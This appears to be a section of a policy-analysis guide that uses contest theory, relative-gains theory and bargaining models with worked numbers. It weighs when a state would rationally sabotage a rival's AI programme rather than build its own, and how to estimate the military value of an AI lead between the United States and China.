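The thresholds compare two uses of the next unit of effort, with everything else held fixed. They do not describe an equilibrium, in which each side has made its best choice given what the other is doing. A rival that loses capability will usually react, and its reaction may undo some of the damage.

In the case with a = 1, B = 4 and both capabilities at 1, the rival's next unit of capability is worth 2 to it if it values AI in the same way as the state. If the state halves the rival's capability to 0.5, that value rises to 2.78, so the rival has more reason to build. If the state instead raises its own capability by the same amount, to 1.5, the value barely changes, falling to 1.96. The comparison at the margin therefore makes sabotage look more lasting than it is, especially against a rival with the money and skills to rebuild.

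A standing threat of sabotage can have the opposite effect. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a discouragement effect, in which contestants who expect sabotage put in less effort because part of it will be wasted. In an experiment by Charness and colleagues, participants did a task for a fixed wage. They performed better when they learned how they compared with others, but put in significantly less effort if the others could also pay to impair their performance. A government that sees AI as vital to its survival may be harder to discourage, and could spend more to make up for the expected losses or spend part of its budget on protection.

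In the share formula, sabotage can also make further sabotage more valuable. At equal capabilities, removing a unit of the rival's capability is worth 1 to the state. Once the rival is down to 0.5, removing a further unit is worth 1.78 (at the rate for small changes), and the threshold has dropped from 2 to 1.06. Nothing in the formula stops the state from continuing. In practice, sabotage would have to become less effective, because the easiest targets go first and the rival learns to protect the rest. Chowdhury and Gürtler's rule for the best amount of sabotage avoids the problem by assuming diminishing net benefits. An analyst who has estimated s for a single act should not assume that it will stay the same for a whole campaign.

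When both sides can choose freely, the size of the lead can also affect how much sabotage occurs. In Liu and colleagues' two-player contest, sabotage can be more pronounced when the players are close in productivity, and the more productive one does not necessarily suffer more attacks. The share formula suggests one reason, which is that sabotage is worth less to a state with a larger lead. With B at 4 and a rival at 1, taking a unit off the rival is worth 1 to an equal, 0.89 to a state twice as capable and 0.33 to a state ten times as capable. The leader can use its low threshold to decide how to divide its spending between sabotage and its own effort, but if the contest is nearly over, neither may be worth the money.

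Being willing to sabotage does not guarantee better odds either. Doron Klunover's *Nice guys don't always finish last* (2020) models a knockout tournament between two "hawks", who can sabotage, and two "doves", who cannot. Each dove meets a hawk in the first round, and the winners meet in the second. Sabotage cancels out some of the opponent's effort, and a hawk gives up almost nothing to carry out the first small amount. Under certain conditions, the doves are still more likely to win. States do not compete in knockout rounds, but the result is a reason not to assume that being able to sabotage always helps.

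### Estimating s and e

Deriving a threshold takes a few lines of algebra, but finding out whether s/e exceeds it is much harder, and s and e are probably the least certain numbers in the procedure. A government can estimate e from what its past spending on AI produced, although the next billion may produce less than the last. For s, it has few comparable records of sabotage, and it can observe the rival's capability only from outside.

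The easiest mistake is to ignore how long each effect lasts. Suppose a unit of own effort adds 0.1 to the state's capability for two years, and a unit of sabotage takes 0.3 off the rival's for three months. Going by the immediate change, s/e is 3, which is high enough for a government with k = 0.5 or more to prefer sabotage. But own effort provides 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 capability-years and sabotage removes only 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075, so the ratio is 0.375. A short setback could still be worth a great deal at a decisive moment, but the analyst needs to explain why that moment matters.

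The estimate of s should allow for failure. An operation that would take 2 units off the rival but works one time in four removes 0.5 units on average. The threat of sabotage may also slow a rival even if no operation succeeds, because money and staff that go into security are not improving its AI. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite a 2005 survey in which American firms spent between 8% and 24% of their information technology budgets on data security. This suggests how large such costs can be, but most of that spending would have been needed anyway against ordinary criminals, so s should include only the slowdown from the extra protection that this state provokes.

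Another difficulty is that the resources may not be interchangeable. An intelligence agency's specialists could be excellent at disrupting foreign networks but of little use in designing AI systems. If they would otherwise contribute almost nothing to the state's own AI, their e is close to zero and even mediocre sabotage will pass the threshold. Comparing equal amounts of spending would miss this. But the agency has other work to do, and neither s nor e includes what its staff would have achieved there.

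Since precise figures are out of reach, the analyst can start from the threshold, which is how effective sabotage would have to be relative to own effort. Suppose the analyst can say only that s/e is between 0.5 and 3. If the threshold is 11, own effort is clearly the better use of the next unit, and refining the estimate would not change the answer. If the threshold is 1.1, either option could be better, and a confident recommendation would rest on a guess about s and e.

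## Count the rivals

The thresholds in the previous step assume two states, so the state gains whatever standing its rival loses. When a third state competes, it gets some of that benefit without helping to degrade the rival. In international relations, Snidal (1991) argues in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* that relative gains obstruct cooperation less as the number of states grows. In the economics of contests, Konrad (2000) similarly concludes in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests* that sabotage is a "small number" phenomenon. An analyst who miscounts the rivals can therefore get the answer wrong even with good estimates of k, s and e.

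### Two states and the prisoner's dilemma

Snidal agrees with the realists that relative gains impede cooperation between two states. How much they impede it depends on the game the states would be playing if each cared only about its own gains. One such game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does. In Miller's version, each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 5 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater loses nothing and the other player loses 10.

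Suppose there is an even chance of another round after each one, and neither player cooperates again once either has cheated. With k = 0, a player loses 2 on average by cooperating steadily and 5 by cheating, so cooperation holds. With k = 1, the cheat also values the gap of 10 that it opens in the first round. Cheating is then worth 10 − 5 = 5, so cooperation fails. It would hold only if the chance of another round were at least about 73%, compared with 20% when k = 0.

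Suppose a joint project gives each state 4 if both stick to it and 2 if both abandon it. A state that abandons it alone gets 3 and leaves its partner with 0. If states care only about their own gains, neither wants to abandon a cooperating partner, because 3 is less than 4, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma. If they also give weight k to the gap between them, abandoning the project alone is worth 3 + 3k. This exceeds 4 only when k is above a third, and the project then becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

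These invented numbers fit two of Snidal's claims that can look contradictory. He thinks relative gains give a good reason to treat anarchy between two states as a prisoner's dilemma, but also that they matter much less if the original situation was not one. For example, two states that both want to prevent AI accidents can still have reason to cooperate if they are moderately concerned about relative gains, but an agreement that each side would secretly like to break is much more fragile.

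### What happens when there are more states

Extending Grieco's formula to several states shows why numbers matter. The extension is an illustration, not Snidal's own model:

U = V − k × (average gain of the other states − V)

In the earlier deal, the state gained 3 and its partner 5, and the state refused if k was above 1.5. Suppose a third state takes no part and gains nothing. The partner and the third state then gain 2.5 on average, less than the state's 3, so U is 3 + 0.5k and the state accepts however high k is. With five states, three of them outsiders, U rises to 3 + 1.75k. The partner still gains more than the state, but by refusing, the state would give up a lead over all the outsiders.

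The result depends on the outsiders gaining nothing. If they each gained 5 as well, the average gap would be 2 with any number of states, and the state would refuse above k = 1.5 just as before. A research project described on CORDIS, the European Union's database of funded research, makes the related criticism that Snidal modelled only two states cooperating in the face of outsiders, and reports that his conclusion fails for public goods, which nobody can be prevented from using. Its evidence is a master's dissertation, but the arithmetic above shows how the conclusion could fail. An AI method that two governments develop together and then publish is close to a public good, unlike a computing centre reserved for the two of them.

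In the exchange that Grieco and colleagues published in 1993, Grieco made the broader argument that Snidal's assumptions allowed him to avoid the realist argument. Snidal defended his analysis and added a proof meant to show that the effect of numbers did not depend on those assumptions.

The illustration relies on the weak assumption that the state spreads a fixed amount of concern evenly over all the others. A government that fears one neighbour does not fear it less because three harmless countries have joined the system. If all of k applies to that neighbour, the state values the deal at 3 − 2k whether there are two states or fifty. The number of states therefore matters most when the state regards the others as interchangeable competitors, and can make no difference when only one of them is dangerous.

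Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, says that the standard analysis rests on two inaccurate assumptions. It assumes that states compare gains in absolute amounts, when they really compare percentages. It also assumes that additional states do not come from the break-up of existing ones, when they now do. After changing both assumptions, Mosher finds that relative gains can continue to inhibit cooperation under many conditions as the number of states increases. He also uses his results to predict how the break-up of the Soviet Union and the merging of states in the European Union would affect cooperation.

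If a state with an economy of 100 makes a deal with a rival of the same size and each gains 5, their gains are equal in both units and percentages. If the rival is instead split into five countries with economies of 20, a deal with one of them that brings each side 1 is still equal in units, but the state grows by 1% and its partner by 5%. A government that compares percentages then has a reason to hesitate that it did not have when there were fewer states.

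Mosher's point about percentages applies easily to AI, since the share formula in the previous step already depends on ratios. His point about break-ups applies less well, because a country usually becomes an AI competitor by building its own industry, which adds to total capability, whereas a break-up only divides existing capability.

### Who collects the benefit of sabotage

Konrad studied lobbying contests, in which interest groups can promote their own cause or damage a particular rival's. His result comes from a positive externality, a benefit that an action gives to people other than the one who takes it. *Sabotage in Contests: An Overview* (Amegashie, 2013) explains that a contestant's own effort benefits only that contestant, while weakening one rival helps all the other rivals as well as the saboteur. Konrad calls this the dispersion effect.

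Suppose three equally capable states split a prize of 90 in proportion to their capability, so each gets 30. If one of them reduces another's capability by a tenth, the victim's share falls by about 2.07, and the saboteur and the bystander each gain about 1.03. The saboteur bears the whole burden of the attack, including any risk of retaliation, but gets only half the benefit. Raising its own capability by a tenth instead would have gained it about 1.94.

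The general case is a short calculation, offered here as an illustration and not as Konrad's own formula. Let n states each have a capability of 1 and compete for a purely positional prize, B, with each state's share equal to its fraction of the total capability. One more unit of a state's own capability is worth B(n − 1)/n² to it, and one unit off a rival's is worth B/n². Sabotage is the better use of the next unit when

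s/e > n − 1

The table sets B at 100 and adds the thresholds from the extended version of Grieco's formula, with k = 1.

| Equal states (n) | Worth of one more unit for the state | Worth of one less unit for a rival | Threshold, positional prize | Threshold, k spread over all rivals | Threshold, k for one rival only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 11.1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
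| 5 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 2 |

The fourth and fifth columns show where the two literatures overlap. Spreading k over n − 1 rivals multiplies the two-state threshold by n − 1, and so does dispersing a positional prize. Own-use value raises the threshold further. With a = 1 and B = 4, the threshold is 2 for two states, 4.25 for three and 10.25 for five.

Sabotage itself also becomes less valuable as the number of states grows. If removing a unit of a rival's capability cost 5, sabotage would be worthwhile with two or three states but not with five. Similarly, Konrad and Amegashie each found, in separate models, that nobody invests in sabotage once there are enough contestants. With fewer contestants, allowing sabotage in Konrad's model can increase both lobbying efforts and the share of the prize's value that the contest consumes.

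When the states are unequal, the threshold for a purely positional prize is the combined capability of all the rivals divided by the state's own. A newcomer therefore raises the threshold in proportion to its capability. If two leading states have a capability of 1 each and a third has 0.1, the threshold for either leader is 1.1, compared with 1 in a two-state contest. It would take ten such newcomers to raise it to 2. If no newcomer appeared but one leader split in half, the other's threshold would stay at 1 even though its number of rivals had doubled, so Mosher's distinction between new states and broken-up ones matters here too.

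### The leader as a target

In this formula, a saboteur benefits equally from taking a unit off any rival, so it has no reason to prefer one victim to another. This is a flaw when the best performer takes the whole prize. Chowdhury and Gürtler show that if a contestant is sure one rival will beat all the rest, its chance of winning is just its chance of beating that rival. Sabotaging anyone else is then pointless, so the contestant is effectively in a two-party contest, however many others take part.

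The same reasoning appears in early work on truels, shooting contests between three people, where the best shot may not be the most likely to survive because the other two aim at him first. Experiments also support it. Gürtler and colleagues ran three-person contests over several rounds and found that players leading at the start of the final round suffered more sabotage than the others. Harbring and colleagues ran experiments that mixed strong and weak contestants, and found that the strong sabotaged each other more than they sabotaged the weak.

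These are laboratory games with small stakes, but they suggest that a state with a visible lead in AI should expect to be the main target. In theory, it might respond by doing less. In models that Chowdhury and Gürtler survey, contestants hold back in early rounds to avoid taking a lead that would attract sabotage later, and very able ones may stay out. A government convinced that AI is vital to its security is unlikely to stay out, but it could well hide its progress, which would make the analyst's count less reliable.

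Even an obvious target may not be attacked, because each rival can benefit from another's sabotage. If three states have capabilities of 4, 3 and 1, sabotage that takes one unit off the leader cuts its share of the prize from 50% to about 43%. The second state gains 5.4 percentage points and the third gains 1.8, whichever of them carried out the sabotage. The third state would bear the full burden of an attack for a quarter of the benefit, so it has good reason to leave the job to the second. Two equally strong pursuers might each wait for the other.

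A weaker incentive for sabotage does not guarantee peace. In models of two states bargaining, there is generally some agreement that both prefer to war, unless one is hiding information or cannot commit to its promises. Gallop (2016), in *More Dangerous than Dyads*, shows that three bargainers may end up at war even without either of those problems. An analyst can therefore use the number of rivals to compare sabotaging a rival's AI with advancing one's own, but having many rivals does not mean the danger of conflict is low.

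### Who counts as a rival in AI

The number of rivals depends on what states are competing for. If the United States and China are competing over the military balance between them, a successful French AI company is not a rival, and the threshold stays close to its two-state level. The company is a rival in the world market for AI services, where some of the customers lost by a damaged Chinese supplier may go to France. An American government pursuing both goals would need a separate threshold for each and, before allowing for retaliation, would find sabotage more attractive for the military one.

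If only the United States and China are competing, neither has to share the benefit of setting the other back. Sabotage is most attractive in this case, although the threshold between equals is still at least 1. If several states are close to the front, a setback to one leader helps all the others, and the state that caused it may have promoted a different rival. This matters less when the state that benefits is a friend. An American government that feared only China would lose little if Britain gained ground from a Chinese setback, and might even welcome it.

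Allies who share their gains also change the calculation. Suppose four equally capable states compete for a prize, with a = 1 and B = 4. The threshold is 7 if each competes for itself, 5 if they form two pairs that split their winnings evenly but each member still decides alone, and 3 if each pair acts as a single state. A bloc that decides together is therefore more inclined to sabotage than its members would be separately, because less of the benefit goes to outsiders.

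The middle case also shows why alliances may sabotage less than their combined interest suggests. A member that sabotages the other bloc gets half of the gain but carries the whole burden, so it has a reason to wait for its partner to act. Members may even sabotage one another, a possibility Shinohara models in *Sabotaging Teammates and Rent Dissipation in a Rent-Seeking Contest*. In that model, adding teams always increases the share of the prize's value lost in competing for it. Adding members to the teams can raise or lower that share, so the effect of one more ally is hard to predict.

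Blocs also change which state is the most attractive target. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a model by Gürtler in which a team does best to direct all its sabotage at the weakest member of the opposing team. This happens when each member's work has diminishing returns and the members depend on one another's contributions. An alliance that builds AI from parts made in different countries could fit that description, so its leading state might not be the one most at risk.

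Companies should be counted together when a government benefits from the success of all of them, though they are often mistakenly counted as separate rivals. Suppose two countries each have five equally capable AI companies, competing for a purely positional prize. For a government that gains whenever any of its five companies does well, the threshold is 1. For a company deciding whether to sabotage a competitor, it may be right to count all ten companies as contestants, which gives a threshold of 9. If one company suffers a setback, its staff and customers can move to the other four in its country, so the country loses less capability than the company does. This protection belongs in the estimate of s, not in the number of rivals.

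Treating allies as one state when each keeps its own gains leads to the opposite error. Suppose two allies and a rival are equally capable and compete for a purely positional prize. If the allies act as one, they have twice the rival's capability and a threshold of 0.5. If each wants the prize for itself, the threshold is 2. To tell which case applies, the analyst can look at whether the allies pool computing power, whether they give each other access to their best systems, and who would collect the profits and influence if one of them won. An alliance treaty doesn't settle these questions, because two countries can promise to defend each other and still compete for the same AI market.

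## Estimate what a lead in AI is worth in military terms

The next number to estimate is the positional prize, B. In the earlier example of two equal states, raising B from 4 to 40 cut the threshold for s/e from 2 to 1.1. Informed people could easily disagree about B by a factor of ten. Some expect a lead in AI to become a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough for the leader to impose its will on all rivals. Others think any lead will be too short, or too hard to use, to decide much. Markets and prestige also contribute to B, but most of the disagreement is about military force.

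### Shifts in power that are too fast to bargain over

In the 1991 game, a deal that favoured one side created the danger. Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, looks at power that shifts without any deal, for instance when one state's army grows faster. In his model, two states divide a flow of benefits each year, such as the benefits of territory. War destroys some of the flow, so both have a reason to settle. Powell shows that they may fight anyway, even if each knows exactly how strong the other is.

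The cause is again a commitment problem. A state in decline can fight now, while its odds are still good. To buy it off, the rising state must offer as much as war would bring. It can hand over at most the whole of this year's benefits, and if that is not enough, it has to promise more in later years. By then it will be strong enough to break the promise. The declining state therefore attacks when

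δΔ > (1 − δ)p + d + δr

Here p is the rising state's chance of winning a war today, and Δ is how much that chance will grow by next year. The costs of war are d for the declining state and r for the rising state, both as shares of all present and future benefits. A benefit next year is worth δ times as much as the same benefit now.

Suppose the benefits are worth 1 a year and δ is 0.9, which makes the whole flow worth 10. In a war, each side would lose a tenth of that, or 1. The rising state has a 40% chance of winning today and will eventually have 70%. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 60% of 10, minus 1, which is 5.

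In the fast case, the rising state reaches 70% next year. It could then get 7 − 1 = 6 by fighting, so it will not settle for less, which leaves at most 4 for the declining state. If the declining state waits, it gets at most 1 this year plus 0.9 × 4, for a total of 4.6. It therefore attacks, although the two sides together would do better to share all 10 than to destroy 2 of it by fighting.

In the slow case, the final balance of power is the same, but the rising state's chance of winning grows by 3 percentage points a year for ten years. Next year the rising state could get only 3.3 by fighting, which leaves 6.7 for the declining state. Waiting is therefore worth about 7 to the declining state, so the two can strike a bargain. With these numbers, an attack becomes worthwhile for the declining state when the rising state's chance of winning grows by about 26 percentage points in a single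 year.

A brief setback to a rival's AI is therefore worth more than a count of capability-years would suggest. Sabotage that spread the fast shift evenly over two years would slow it to 15 points a year and make a bargain possible again. The declining state could achieve the same result by advancing its own AI enough to keep pace. Either the stronger or the weaker state can be the declining one. The United States would be declining if China were catching up quickly, as would China if American systems began to pull away.

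Powell suggested in earlier work that differences in economic growth shift military power too slowly to cause war in this way, though he admits that it is very hard to choose realistic values for such a simple model. The condition also assumes a shift in power without explaining its source, so anyone who applies it to AI has to explain how better software would change the odds of winning a war by a quarter or more within a year.

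### The case for a sudden shift

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage that a state could gain from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, perhaps through a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also escape nuclear retaliation, perhaps by locating every enemy submarine and mobile missile launcher or by building an impenetrable missile defence.

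The difference matters in Powell's condition because only a strategic monopoly would reduce r, the rising state's own cost of fighting. Suppose war would cost each side 30% of all benefits and the rising state's chance of winning jumps from 40% to 100% in a year. If r stays at 0.3, the left side of the condition is 0.54 and the right side is 0.61, so even this enormous jump does not provoke an attack. If the breakthrough also cuts r to zero, the right side falls to 0.34 and the declining state attacks. (Powell keeps r constant, so this is an extension of his model.)

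Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that pursuing such a breakthrough could alone tempt rivals to act first, and they base a deterrence regime, MAIM, on that temptation. Their precedents are less alarming than they may seem, because the attacks never took place. Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

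A sudden jump is more plausible if AI speeds up AI research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which AI systems help engineers build better systems, which are then more useful for building the next ones. The paper says the loop's early stages are arguably visible in the work of coding agents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers have all said that their models accelerate their own research, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. If the feedback works equally well in both countries, it doesn't change who is ahead, but it makes a lead of a given number of months more valuable because both make more progress each month.

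Cyber capability offers the most concrete evidence so far of what a lead in AI is worth militarily. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) points to Mythos, an Anthropic model that found software vulnerabilities the best human experts had missed, and warns that such a system could widen the gap between states overnight. It also predicts that China will develop something comparable. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had seen at the time, and found that it fell well short of the latest American systems in areas including cybersecurity. But a model that finds vulnerabilities can also help defenders repair them, so a lead on such tests doesn't necessarily give a state the power to disable another country.

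### The case that no lead will be decisive

In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Colin Kahl rejects the idea of a single race with one finish line and one winner, and argues that the United States and China are not converging on the same path to leadership. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five separate races, including one to integrate AI into national security organisations. A country with the best models could still lose that race.

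Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society makes the fullest version of the sceptical case in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, where he argues that models are becoming commodities. The most popular model among users of Cursor, a coding tool, changed nearly every month in 2025. The Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year in 2026 came within a few per cent of the leading American ones at roughly a tenth of the price. He also notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years.

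Prices are good evidence about the models companies sell, but much weaker evidence about a system its owner would refuse to sell. Graylin's reply to the excitement over Mythos is similarly limited. He says that OpenAI's GPT 5.5 matched Mythos on new cybersecurity benchmarks and was open to all users. Both models are American, so this shows that Anthropic's lead was brief but doesn't show that China had caught up. It does mean that a rival could buy access to much of the capability.

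Graylin is more persuasive on slow military adoption. Approval for the most sensitive American military uses can take over 12 months, and he cites reports that planners of recent operations against Iran used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was 20 months old. He thinks Chinese agencies face far fewer delays. Suppose an American laboratory finishes a system six months before a Chinese one does, but approval takes 12 months in the United States and three in China. Chinese forces would have their system nine months after the American laboratory finished, three months before American forces had theirs. The argument is weaker for intelligence agencies, which might not wait for the same approval before a cyber operation.

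Nuclear weapons limit how large B can be. Graylin thinks even a successful surprise attack on China's infrastructure would bring a swift and devastating response. Rendall and colleagues report an argument by James Fearon that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. To escape retaliation, the leading state would have to find nearly all of the other side's weapons and stop the rest, and be confident it could do so without having tried it. B is still above zero, because nuclear weapons do little to prevent pressure over smaller disputes.

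### How large the lead is and how long it lasts

In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that the Chinese model GLM 5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. The article suggested the gap might grow to nine months as China lost access to rented chips and American companies made their models harder to copy. Other measurements of the gap from 2026 range from almost nothing to eight months.

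In April, Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reported Stanford University's judgement that the gap had "effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7%. Graylin put the gap at two to three months that spring, down from 12–14 months. CAISI, whose report The Decoder covered in May, placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind and said the gap was widening. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind the best closed models. It had put the gap at six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. In October, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis that found the gap had shrunk to 3% from 15%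 earlier in the year.

Some of these figures are percentages of a test score and others are months, and there is no fixed way to convert between them. On LiveBench, the test behind the 3%, DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4. When the best models approach the top of a scale, even a large improvement may add only a point or two. On the harder index that Tom's Hardware cites, from the firm Artificial Analysis, the leading American model scored 65 and the leading Chinese one 47, a difference of 28%. Artificial Analysis had also just changed the index's method, which put Chinese models slightly further behind.

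The choice of tasks also matters. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly level with the best American models in mathematics but much weaker in abstract reasoning and software development. CAISI used private tests, and the model did worse on them than DeepSeek's report suggested. A developer can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so private tests are usually more reliable. But The Decoder suspects CAISI of having a political agenda, and notes that Artificial Analysis showed a fairly constant gap over the same period.

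To estimate B, an analyst should give most weight to tests that measure militarily useful skills and that neither country's companies control. Those tests make a gap of several months more believable than one of 3%. Even the best tests leave out whatever laboratories and governments keep secret.

A six-month lead can last longer or shorter than six months. If both countries advance at the same pace, the leader can stay half a year ahead indefinitely. Stanford's report, however, describes the United States and China trading the lead several times since early 2025. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American champions against a changing group of dozens in China, and doubts that beating any one Chinese laboratory would settle the competition. Espionage could also cut a lead short, as some writers cited by Rendall and colleagues expect.

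How much a gap is worth depends on how quickly AI is improving. The table uses invented doubling times. It assumes that capability doubles at a steady rate in both countries and that the share formula, x/(x + y), converts capability directly into standing.

| Gap between the two | Leader's share if capability doubles every 12 months | Every 4 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 54% | 63% | 89% |
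| 6 months | 59% | 74% | 98% |
| 9 months | 63% | 83% | 99.8% |

With the slowest doubling time, a nine-month gap is worth about 9 percentage points more of the prize than a three-month gap. With the fastest, even three months is enough for near-dominance on paper. The speed of progress therefore deserves at least as much attention as the size of the gap. The table exaggerates the leader's advantage if, as Graylin argues, armed forces take longer than the gap to start using a new system.

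### Turning the dispute into a number

An analyst has to estimate how likely each outcome is, but doesn't have to settle the debate over decisive strategic advantage. Suppose the military prize is worth 2 if AI only improves a state's bargaining position in peacetime disputes, 20 if it brings subnuclear dominance and 200 if it brings a strategic monopoly. The chance of subnuclear dominance stays at 9% while the chance of a monopoly varies, with a = 1 and equal capabilities as before.

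| Chance of a strategic monopoly | Expected B | Threshold for s/e |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 5.6 | 1.7 |
| 5% | 13.5 | 1.3 |

These values are illustrative, but they show how much the estimate depends on a probability that nobody can measure. Changing that probability by a few percentage points moves the threshold more than any plausible revision to the value of ordinary disputes. A single figure for B is in effect a hunch about that probability. It is more honest to give a range and say which end of it the case for sabotage depends on.

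The chance should also reflect what the rival is trying to do. Rendall and colleagues think it is far from clear that China is racing towards superintelligence. If they are right, an American estimate of B that assumes an imminent Chinese bid for monopoly is too high.

### When a leader can convince its rival that it will hold back

A state about to pull ahead in AI would like to persuade its rival not to fear it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask when the United States could do this. They define restraint as a decision not to threaten other countries' survival, even with AI that would make such threats easy.

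In their game, the leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. The leader first sends a costly signal, and the rival, after seeing it, either starts a preventive war or waits. If the rival waits, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Suppose each side loses 20 in a preventive war. If the leader exploits its advantage, the rival loses 100 and an aggressive leader gains 60, while a restrained leader gains nothing. If the leader holds back, neither side gains or loses. The rival therefore prefers waiting to war unless it expects the leader to exploit its advantage.

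A signal works if it creates a penalty that the leader suffers only when it breaks its word and that is at least as large as the gain from dominance. With a penalty of 60, even an aggressive leader has no reason to exploit its advantage, so the rival can wait without knowing which kind of leader it faces. An aggressive leader would still gain 30 if the penalty were only 30.

A peaceful gesture doesn't show that the leader is restrained if its cost is the same whatever the leader does later. An aggressive leader that has spent 10 on such a gesture still gains 60 from dominance afterwards. It also has more to gain than a restrained leader from keeping the rival quiet in the meantime, so it will copy any gesture that a restrained leader would be willing to make. Spreading the cost over several years doesn't change this.

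A deposit that the leader gets back only if it keeps its word can work, under the same condition as the penalty. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them. But if AI makes the leader vastly richer, a deposit that looks enormous today may be too small to matter when the leader decides whether to keep its word. Reputation is a weak penalty too, because voters may not punish a government for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other states may no longer be able to.

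Intentions can also change, for example after an election. Patell and Guest calculate that the rival will wait only if the chance of a restrained leader turning aggressive is no more than the loss from preventive war divided by the loss from exploitation. That threshold is 20% in the example. However, a large enough penalty would restrain an aggressive leader too, so the change is dangerous only if the new leaders value dominance enough to accept the penalty.

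With the same 20% limit, imperfect reassurance can be enough to prevent an attack. Suppose the rival sees a 60% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70% chance that the leader will get it if so, and a 60% chance that the leader would then exploit it. The combined chance is about 25%, so the rival attacks. If the leader's promises and institutions lower the chance of exploitation to 40%, the combined chance falls to about 17% and the rival waits. When a rival believes such promises, its B falls because coming second is less dangerous. The leader's B also falls because it has given up some of the uses of winning.

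### Would a frightened rival really attack?

Rendall and colleagues doubt that a preventive war is likely, at least for now. Superintelligence is still only theoretical, and officials who have never dealt with it may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might fail to stop a rival's programme. Strikes on data centres would mean attacking a nuclear-armed country over activity that looks harmless.

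Powell's condition supports part of this. In the strategic-monopoly example, where the leader's chance of winning rises to 100% and its losses from fighting fall to zero, a preventive war is worthwhile for the declining state only if its own losses from fighting are less than half of all benefits. Its losses in a full nuclear war would be far greater. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might do so again to avoid a rival's decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly. Under Powell's condition, a one-in-ten risk of losing everything counts as a loss of roughly a tenth of all benefits, well below the threshold of half.

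Powell's condition assumes that both sides know the balance of power, so it leaves out the danger that both governments enter a crisis expecting to win. This could happen with AI because nobody can count AI capability as they count missiles, and a secret cyberattack may already have weakened one side without its knowledge.

### Signs that B is rising or falling

The signs below are inferences from these arguments, and no single one is conclusive.

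| What to watch | B is probably rising if | B is probably falling if |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tests by independent bodies | the gap in months grows | both countries' systems find the same weaknesses within weeks |
| AI's contribution to AI research | progress speeds up in one country only | both countries speed up equally |
| Access to the best systems | developers withhold them and nobody else can match them | equivalents soon go on open sale |
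| Military approval | it becomes much shorter than the leader's gap | it remains longer than the gap |
| Nuclear forces | one side learns to track submarines or mobile launchers reliably | countermeasures make them hard to find again |
| The leader's promises | it abandons penalties it had accepted, or new leaders talk of dominance | it accepts penalties that it could not easily escape |

Nuclear forces deserve the most weight, because a strategic monopoly is impossible while they can survive an attack. They are also the hardest to observe. A navy that had learned to follow every enemy submarine would keep that secret, so an analyst might first learn of it from the other side's behaviour, such as new patrol routes or a sudden order for more missiles.

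## Estimate what the rival's progress is worth to the state's own economy

A rival's progress in AI can make a state richer even as it threatens the state's position. American companies can run cheap Chinese models, Chinese developers buy American chips when both governments allow it, and researchers in each country read what the other publishes. A government that sets its rival back loses some of these benefits. The analyst therefore needs to estimate the spillover, t, which is the value to the state of a unit of the rival's capability through trade, knowledge or shared safety. This step also estimates the own-use value, a, because both values depend on what AI does for the state's economy.

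### Adding the spillover to the formula

With the spillover, the payoff formula becomes

U = a·x + B·x/(x + y) + t·y

One more unit of the state's own capability is worth the same as before. Taking one unit off the rival is now worth Bx/(x + y)² − t, because the state gains standing but loses the spillover. When both capabilities are 1, sabotage is the better use of the next unit if

s/e > (a + B/4)/(B/4 − t)

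With a = 1 and B = 4, the threshold is 2 when t is zero and 4 when t is 0.5. At t = 1 the lost spillover cancels the gain in standing, so no value of s/e justifies the next unit of sabotage when t is 1 or higher. The table shows how this depends on the size of the prize.

| Positional prize (B) | Threshold at t = −0.5 | t = 0 | t = 0.5 | t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.83 | 11 | never pays | never pays |
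| 4 | 1.33 | 2 | 4 | never pays |
| 40 | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.16 | 1.22 |

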